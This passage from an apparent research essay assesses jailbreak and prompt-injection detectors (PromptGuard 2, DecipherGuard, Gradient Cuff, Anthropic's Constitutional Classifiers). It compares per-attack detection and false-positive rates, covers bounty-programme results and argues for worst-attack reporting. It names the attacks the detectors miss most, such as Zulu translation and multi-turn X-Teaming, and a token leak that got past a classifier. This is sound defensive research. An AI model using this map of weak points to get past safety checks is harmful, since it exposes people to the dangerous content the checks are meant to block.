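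The choice of lists affected accuracy most. In a test with AutoDAN prompts and Llama 3, accuracy was 49% with features from the chosen layer alone, 94% with the two separate lists, and 98% when the unusual tokens also had less weight.

The full test applied each of three attacks to three sets of requests on three models. About half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

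| Model | Average accuracy, nine tests | Lowest accuracy | Detection rate in the lowest test | False positive rate in the lowest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 96.3% | 93.8% | about 98% | about 11% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 83.6% | about 78% | about 11% |
| Vicuna | 90.0% | 68.4% | about 65% | about 28% |

The Llama 3 result is the most encouraging among these studies for unseen attacks, since the detector caught nearly everything even in its weakest test. The main reservation is the false positive rates. The 28% for Vicuna is 11 of 39 harmless prompts from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms. But even 11% is far above the 1% or less that operators need, and a stricter threshold would lower the detection rates by an unknown amount.

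The attacks were also not entirely new to the detector. Lin and colleagues trained the classifiers without jailbreaks, but they used jailbreaks to choose the features and the layer, with AutoDAN used for the layer. Accuracy was still lowest on AutoDAN for all three models, so this can't have helped much outside Llama 3. A cleaner test would use more than three attacks, none of them involved in the design. None of the three used here spreads a request over several messages, the type of attack on which the learned detectors in Wang and colleagues' comparison did worst.

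### Do the missed attacks work?

In tests of three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's PromptGuard 2, Biswas found that missed prompt injections work about as often as caught ones. A low detection rate on new attacks would matter less if the missed attacks mostly failed. Each detector used the same threshold for every attack, one that flagged 1% of a set of ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the detection rates and the averages calculated from them.

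| Attack | ProtectAI v2 | PromptGuard 2, larger | PromptGuard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections sent directly | 45% | 47% | 16% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 35% | 78% | 10% |
| Task-changing instructions hidden in documents | 31% | 31% | 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 86% | 99% | 92% |
| Average | 49% | 64% | 30% |
| Lowest | 31% | 31% | 3% |

All three detectors did best on jailbreaks, which Biswas attributes to the jailbreaks' similarity to the training data. The two PromptGuard results on jailbreaks are less impressive than they look because the fixed thresholds produced false positive rates of 17% and 20%, instead of 1%, on the accompanying harmless prompts.

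Biswas then sent the hidden injections to two Qwen models. For the two detectors with the higher averages, the injections they missed succeeded about as often (38% to 44%) as the ones they caught (37% to 46%). The smaller PromptGuard caught only 11 of the 210 injections, too few for a useful comparison. Sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer wouldn't have helped much, because most of the missed attacks scored close to zero and so didn't look doubtful.

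Biswas did not run the jailbreaks, and there is reason to expect a different pattern for them. A hidden instruction can work without containing anything harmful, for example by making the model answer in another language. These detectors respond largely to harmful wording, so their verdicts barely depend on whether such an instruction would succeed. A jailbreak is always meant to get a harmful answer, and the model's own safety training also responds to signs of harm. The detector and the model may therefore stop the same prompts, which would make the missed jailbreaks more likely to succeed than the caught ones. In *HE-Guardrail*, GradSafe barely lowered the attack success rate, which is consistent with this pattern.

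For two of the attacks above, AutoDAN and GCG, the published figures allow a direct estimate of how often missed jailbreaks drew a harmful answer. About 76% of the AutoDAN prompts and 72% of the GCG prompts that the weekly retrained detector missed did so, close to the 77% and 74% for all the prompts. By contrast, few of the Bengali requests that PromptGuard missed drew a harmful answer.

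## What would support a claim of broad coverage?

A developer who claims that a detector covers attacks broadly is also making a claim about untested attacks. Developers currently support such claims with an average over listed attacks, a single figure on a model card, or a period in which people tried to break the system. In each case the reader also needs the false positive rate.

### An average over ten attacks

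*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average detection rate of 94.05% for a detector built on Llama Guard 3, tested with ten single-turn attacks applied to 1,879 harmful requests. The text gives exact rates for three disguises: 98.74% for requests in Base64, 84.91% for a simple cipher and 76.33% for requests translated into Zulu.

These figures are enough to find the minimum. Each attack has the same number of prompts, so all ten rates add up to 940.5, and the seven that aren't given add up to 680.52. Even if six of those seven were 100%, the last would be 80.52%. The worst-attack detection rate is therefore 76.33%, for Zulu, nearly 18 points below the average. The miss rates add up to 59.5 points, so the per-request worst case is between about 40% and 76%.

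The false positive rate is also recoverable. Yang and colleagues combine it with the detection rate in one score:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false positive rate)).

A score of 96.44% and a detection rate of 94.05% imply a false positive rate of 1 − 0.9644²/0.9405, or about 1.1%. The paper's introduction gives the average detection rate as 92.09%, but that would make the false positive rate negative, so 94.05% is probably correct.

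All ten attacks were in the training data, with about 94 prompts each, and the detector has a separate decoding step for each of the three disguises. The result is therefore little evidence of how it would handle an attack it wasn't trained on. The 1.1% false positive rate may not hold for other kinds of harmless prompts either. Yang and colleagues trained the detector on jailbreaks labelled unsafe and measured false positives on 2,000 plain instructions, which doesn't show how it treats a harmless message in Zulu or a harmless role-play.

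The DecipherGuard paper argues that adding attacks wouldn't change its conclusion that jailbreaks weaken existing detectors. That is correct, because a few successful attacks are enough to show a weakness. But more attacks could easily change its conclusion about DecipherGuard.

### One figure on a model card

Meta's model card for the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, describes a private benchmark built from datasets that Meta did not use in training, to test "previously unseen attack types". Groq hosts the model, and its page, also titled *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports an AUC of 0.995 and a detection rate of 88.7% at a 1% false positive rate, both for English.

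This design is better than DecipherGuard's because it uses new data and a strict false positive limit. But the 88.7% pools all the attacks, so the lowest rate for any single attack can't be worked out from it. An attack that made up 11% of the test could have got through every time, and the pooled figure could still be 88.7%. Because the benchmark is private, outsiders also can't check how new its attacks were.

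The 1% false-alarm rate applies to one scan of at most 512 tokens. For longer prompts, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting the text and scanning each part. If each harmless part had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a prompt with ten such parts would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one.

Outside tests suggest that Prompt Guard 2 detects some kinds of attack much better than others. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that the detector caught 97.3% of one set of password-extraction prompts but had an F1 score of only 0.235 on a set of instruction overrides. If there were no false alarms, that score would mean it caught about 13% of the overrides. Both sets contain prompt injections, and the page uses different measures for different datasets, so the results don't give a minimum detection rate for jailbreaks. The page states the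 threshold setting and test software for each result, which makes the figures easier to interpret.

A model card can break down its results by content type without showing how well the detector handles the worst attack. NVIDIA's copy of the Llama Guard 4 card gives separate results for English text, multilingual text, and prompts with one or several images. Detection rates range from 41% to 69%, and false positive rates from 3% to 11%. These rates are for harmful answers in different kinds of content, so the 41% is not the detection rate for the worst attack.

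### Thousands of hours of human testing

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both the prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic trained them to stop universal jailbreaks, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines universal jailbreaks as approaches that reliably draw detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain. The domain here was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

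Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none succeeded on all ten. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for real use.

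A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The paper reports only automated attacks on this version. The version blocked over 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. These attempts used disguises absent from the training data, but Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in a collection that included these, so the test was not fully held out. No single disguise worked on all ten questions, which shows only that the most successful one worked less than 100% of the time.

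In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post by Anthropic, reports that 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. If the test had ended on the fifth day, it would have looked like a complete success for the defence.

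*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested four systems, including a reconstruction of the earlier system. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
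| One classifier that sees both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier screens, a larger one decides | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a linear probe as the screen | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are very low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.050% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, as reported in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the reconstruction in the table.

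Testers found only one vulnerability in the production version, which is weak evidence that it is the most robust. At the rate they found vulnerabilities in the system with separate classifiers, they would have found about 3.7 in the same number of attempts. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable and the discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both systems was in the production version. The questions and payments also changed between tests, which further weakens the comparison.

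Human testers can miss universal jailbreaks that others find. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the system with the small screening classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The news outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that an automated tester from Anthropic found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons.

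Anthropic has since added another layer, in which the model assesses each conversation after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, this layer flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. An attack that both the layer and the classifier miss doesn't lower the 78%, so the figure measures agreement between detectors rather than worst-case performance.

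### Universal jailbreaks and the minimum over attacks

The search for a universal jailbreak and the minimum over listed attacks use different definitions of failure. As before, *S*ᵢⱼ is 1 if attack *j* gets a harmful answer to question *i*. Over *m* questions, the two measures are:

universal jailbreak found = maxⱼ minᵢ *S*ᵢⱼ

highest single-attack success rate = maxⱼ (1/*m*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢⱼ

The first line is 1 only if one attack works on every question. In the extreme case described earlier, each attack works on a different question. Nobody finds a universal jailbreak in that case, but an attacker who tries every attack gets every answer.

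The first bounty programme had a similar result. At the half-detail standard, four of the submitted reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The ensemble attack success rate across all reports was therefore 100%, although no single report succeeded on every question. That rate probably overstates the harm. Sharma and colleagues say that many high-scoring answers were long or responded to a milder version of the question, and that no tester got fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

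Whether the failure to find a universal jailbreak is reassuring depends on how many answers an attacker needs to cause the harm. Sharma and colleagues consider processes in which an attacker needs help with each of many steps. If the chance of getting a detailed answer is 60% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting every answer needed falls from 60% for one step to about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) for ten.

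Reporting a detector's lowest score across a list of attacks can reveal partial failures and allows repeatable comparisons between detectors, but it covers only the listed attacks. People searching freely can invent and adapt attacks, though their results depend on skill, time and pay. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, testers earned the reward once they obtained half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

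Evaluators can combine the two methods by adding the attacks that people discover to the fixed list. Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this with about 7,000 exchanges from human testing. They used only testers whose work had never entered the training data, so no tester contributed to both sets, though testers in different sets may still have used the same attack method.

### A specimen report

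The table below shows what a report on a detector could contain, using Wang and colleagues' results for Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The intervals are new calculations with a correction for nine attacks, and they assume 100 conversations for X-Teaming.

| Item | Entry for Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|
| Threshold and harmless data | One setting, which flags 8.3% of AlpacaEval and about 10% of OR-Bench. Results at a common limit such as 1%: not reported |
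| Attacks, versions and budgets | Nine named attacks, five of them on the same 100 requests. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming revise their prompts, so their rates also need a query limit |
| Attacks seen in training | None by the detector itself. Llama 3's safety training may have included some |
| Detection rate per attack | X-Teaming 29% (18–43%), ActorAttack 35% (30–41%), LLM-Fuzzer 52% (39–65%), the other six between 85% and 98% |
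| Average detection rate | 73% |
| Worst-attack detection rate | 29%, with the true minimum over the nine probably between 18% and 41% |
| Per-request worst case | Between 14% and 52% for the five attacks on shared requests. Exact figure: not reported |
| Attack success rate | Up to 64% (X-Teaming), compared with 91% without a detector |
| Scope | These attacks, this model and this setting |

The table supports a claim such as "At a setting that flags one in twelve ordinary instructions, Gradient Cuff catches at least 18% of each of these nine attacks." The same experiment produced the 73% average, which sounds far more impressive.

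AlpacaEval and OR-Bench also consist of single prompts, but the two lowest detection rates are for conversations. A chatbot operator would need to know how many harmless conversations Gradient Cuff flags at the same setting.

A claim of broad coverage should name the kinds of request that the detector is meant to stop. Anthropic's post on its model Claude Fable 5 does this for cybersecurity, with four separate lists covering prohibited uses, high-risk uses that can serve attack or defence, low-risk uses that can serve either, and harmless uses. Anthropic says it blocks many low-risk requests on purpose, as a safety margin. With such a list, a tester can tell whether the detector made an error or followed its policy.

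Scope also includes the traffic that passes through the detector. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, so detection rates measured elsewhere do not apply to that traffic. Testing the classifier alone can also miss deployment errors. In the first bounty programme, for example, one apparent universal jailbreak succeeded because up to 128 tokens reached the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

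### Matching the wording to the evidence

"Catches these attacks" is the easiest claim to support. Supporting it requires new prompts from each named attack and the entries in the specimen report. The attacks may have been in the training data if the developer discloses this. DecipherGuard's results support the claim that it catches at least about 76% of prompts from each of ten known attacks, with about 1% false positives on plain instructions. Its abstract makes a broader claim, referring to effectiveness "against jailbreak attacks during runtime".

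To support the claim "catches unseen attacks of these families", the developer has to keep whole attacks out of both training and threshold setting. The sample size is the number of attacks, however many prompts each one has. Suppose the developer draws ten attacks at random from a family and the detector catches at least 90% of each attack's prompts. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of the family's attacks have a catch rate below 90%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. To lower that limit from 26% to 5%, the developer needs 59 attacks that all reach the 90% catch rate.

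Even this is optimistic, since new attacks aren't random draws and attackers keep the ones that work. Meta designed its Prompt Guard benchmark for this kind of claim, but would have to publish the number of unseen attack types and the rate for each to support it.

No test can establish that a detector "catches jailbreaks in general". The closest evidence is a long, well-paid search by people and programs that know how the detector works and can adapt to it. The developer can then report the effort and the result, for example that testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. Anthropic describes its production version in roughly this way, as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". A new discovery could make such a statement false at any time, so there is good reason to keep searching after release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*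 invites people to look for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems.

### Cost and disclosure

One objection is that this much testing is too expensive for small developers. Anthropic paid testers $95,000 in the first bounty programme and $55,000 in prizes for the public test, not counting staff and computing. Attacks that revise their prompts also have to be run again for every detector.

The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. A fixed list of prompts takes little effort to run, and a developer who can't do more can make a narrower claim. A poor result can also take little testing to find. If the detection rate on the first attack is 4%, the developer already knows that the minimum is no higher, and can fix the problem before running the remaining attacks. The full list of attacks is needed only to show that the minimum is high.

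The objection to publishing a list of weaknesses is more serious. Attackers can use a table of detection rates to choose which attack to try first, which most of them would otherwise have to work out by trial and error. On Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, a technique gets the highest score for discoverability once it is public.

Anthropic also points out that the security community has long considered responsible disclosure of software flaws a net benefit, because it helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison with detectors is imperfect, because a developer can often patch a software flaw, but a detector that misses a whole attack family may need new training data or a new design. However, secrecy does little to protect an openly available detector, and operators who don't know about a weakness can't add another safeguard.

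A developer can publish the worst-attack rate and the number of attacks tested without naming the worst attack, and share the full table with operators and independent testers in confidence. It can publish the names after repairing the detector. Cunningham and colleagues presented a replacement for the earlier Constitutional Classifiers and, in the same paper, described two kinds of attack that had evaded the earlier version. If no repair is in sight and the attack could lead to harm as grave as that from a weapon, there is a good case for withholding its name indefinitely, but not for withholding the rate.
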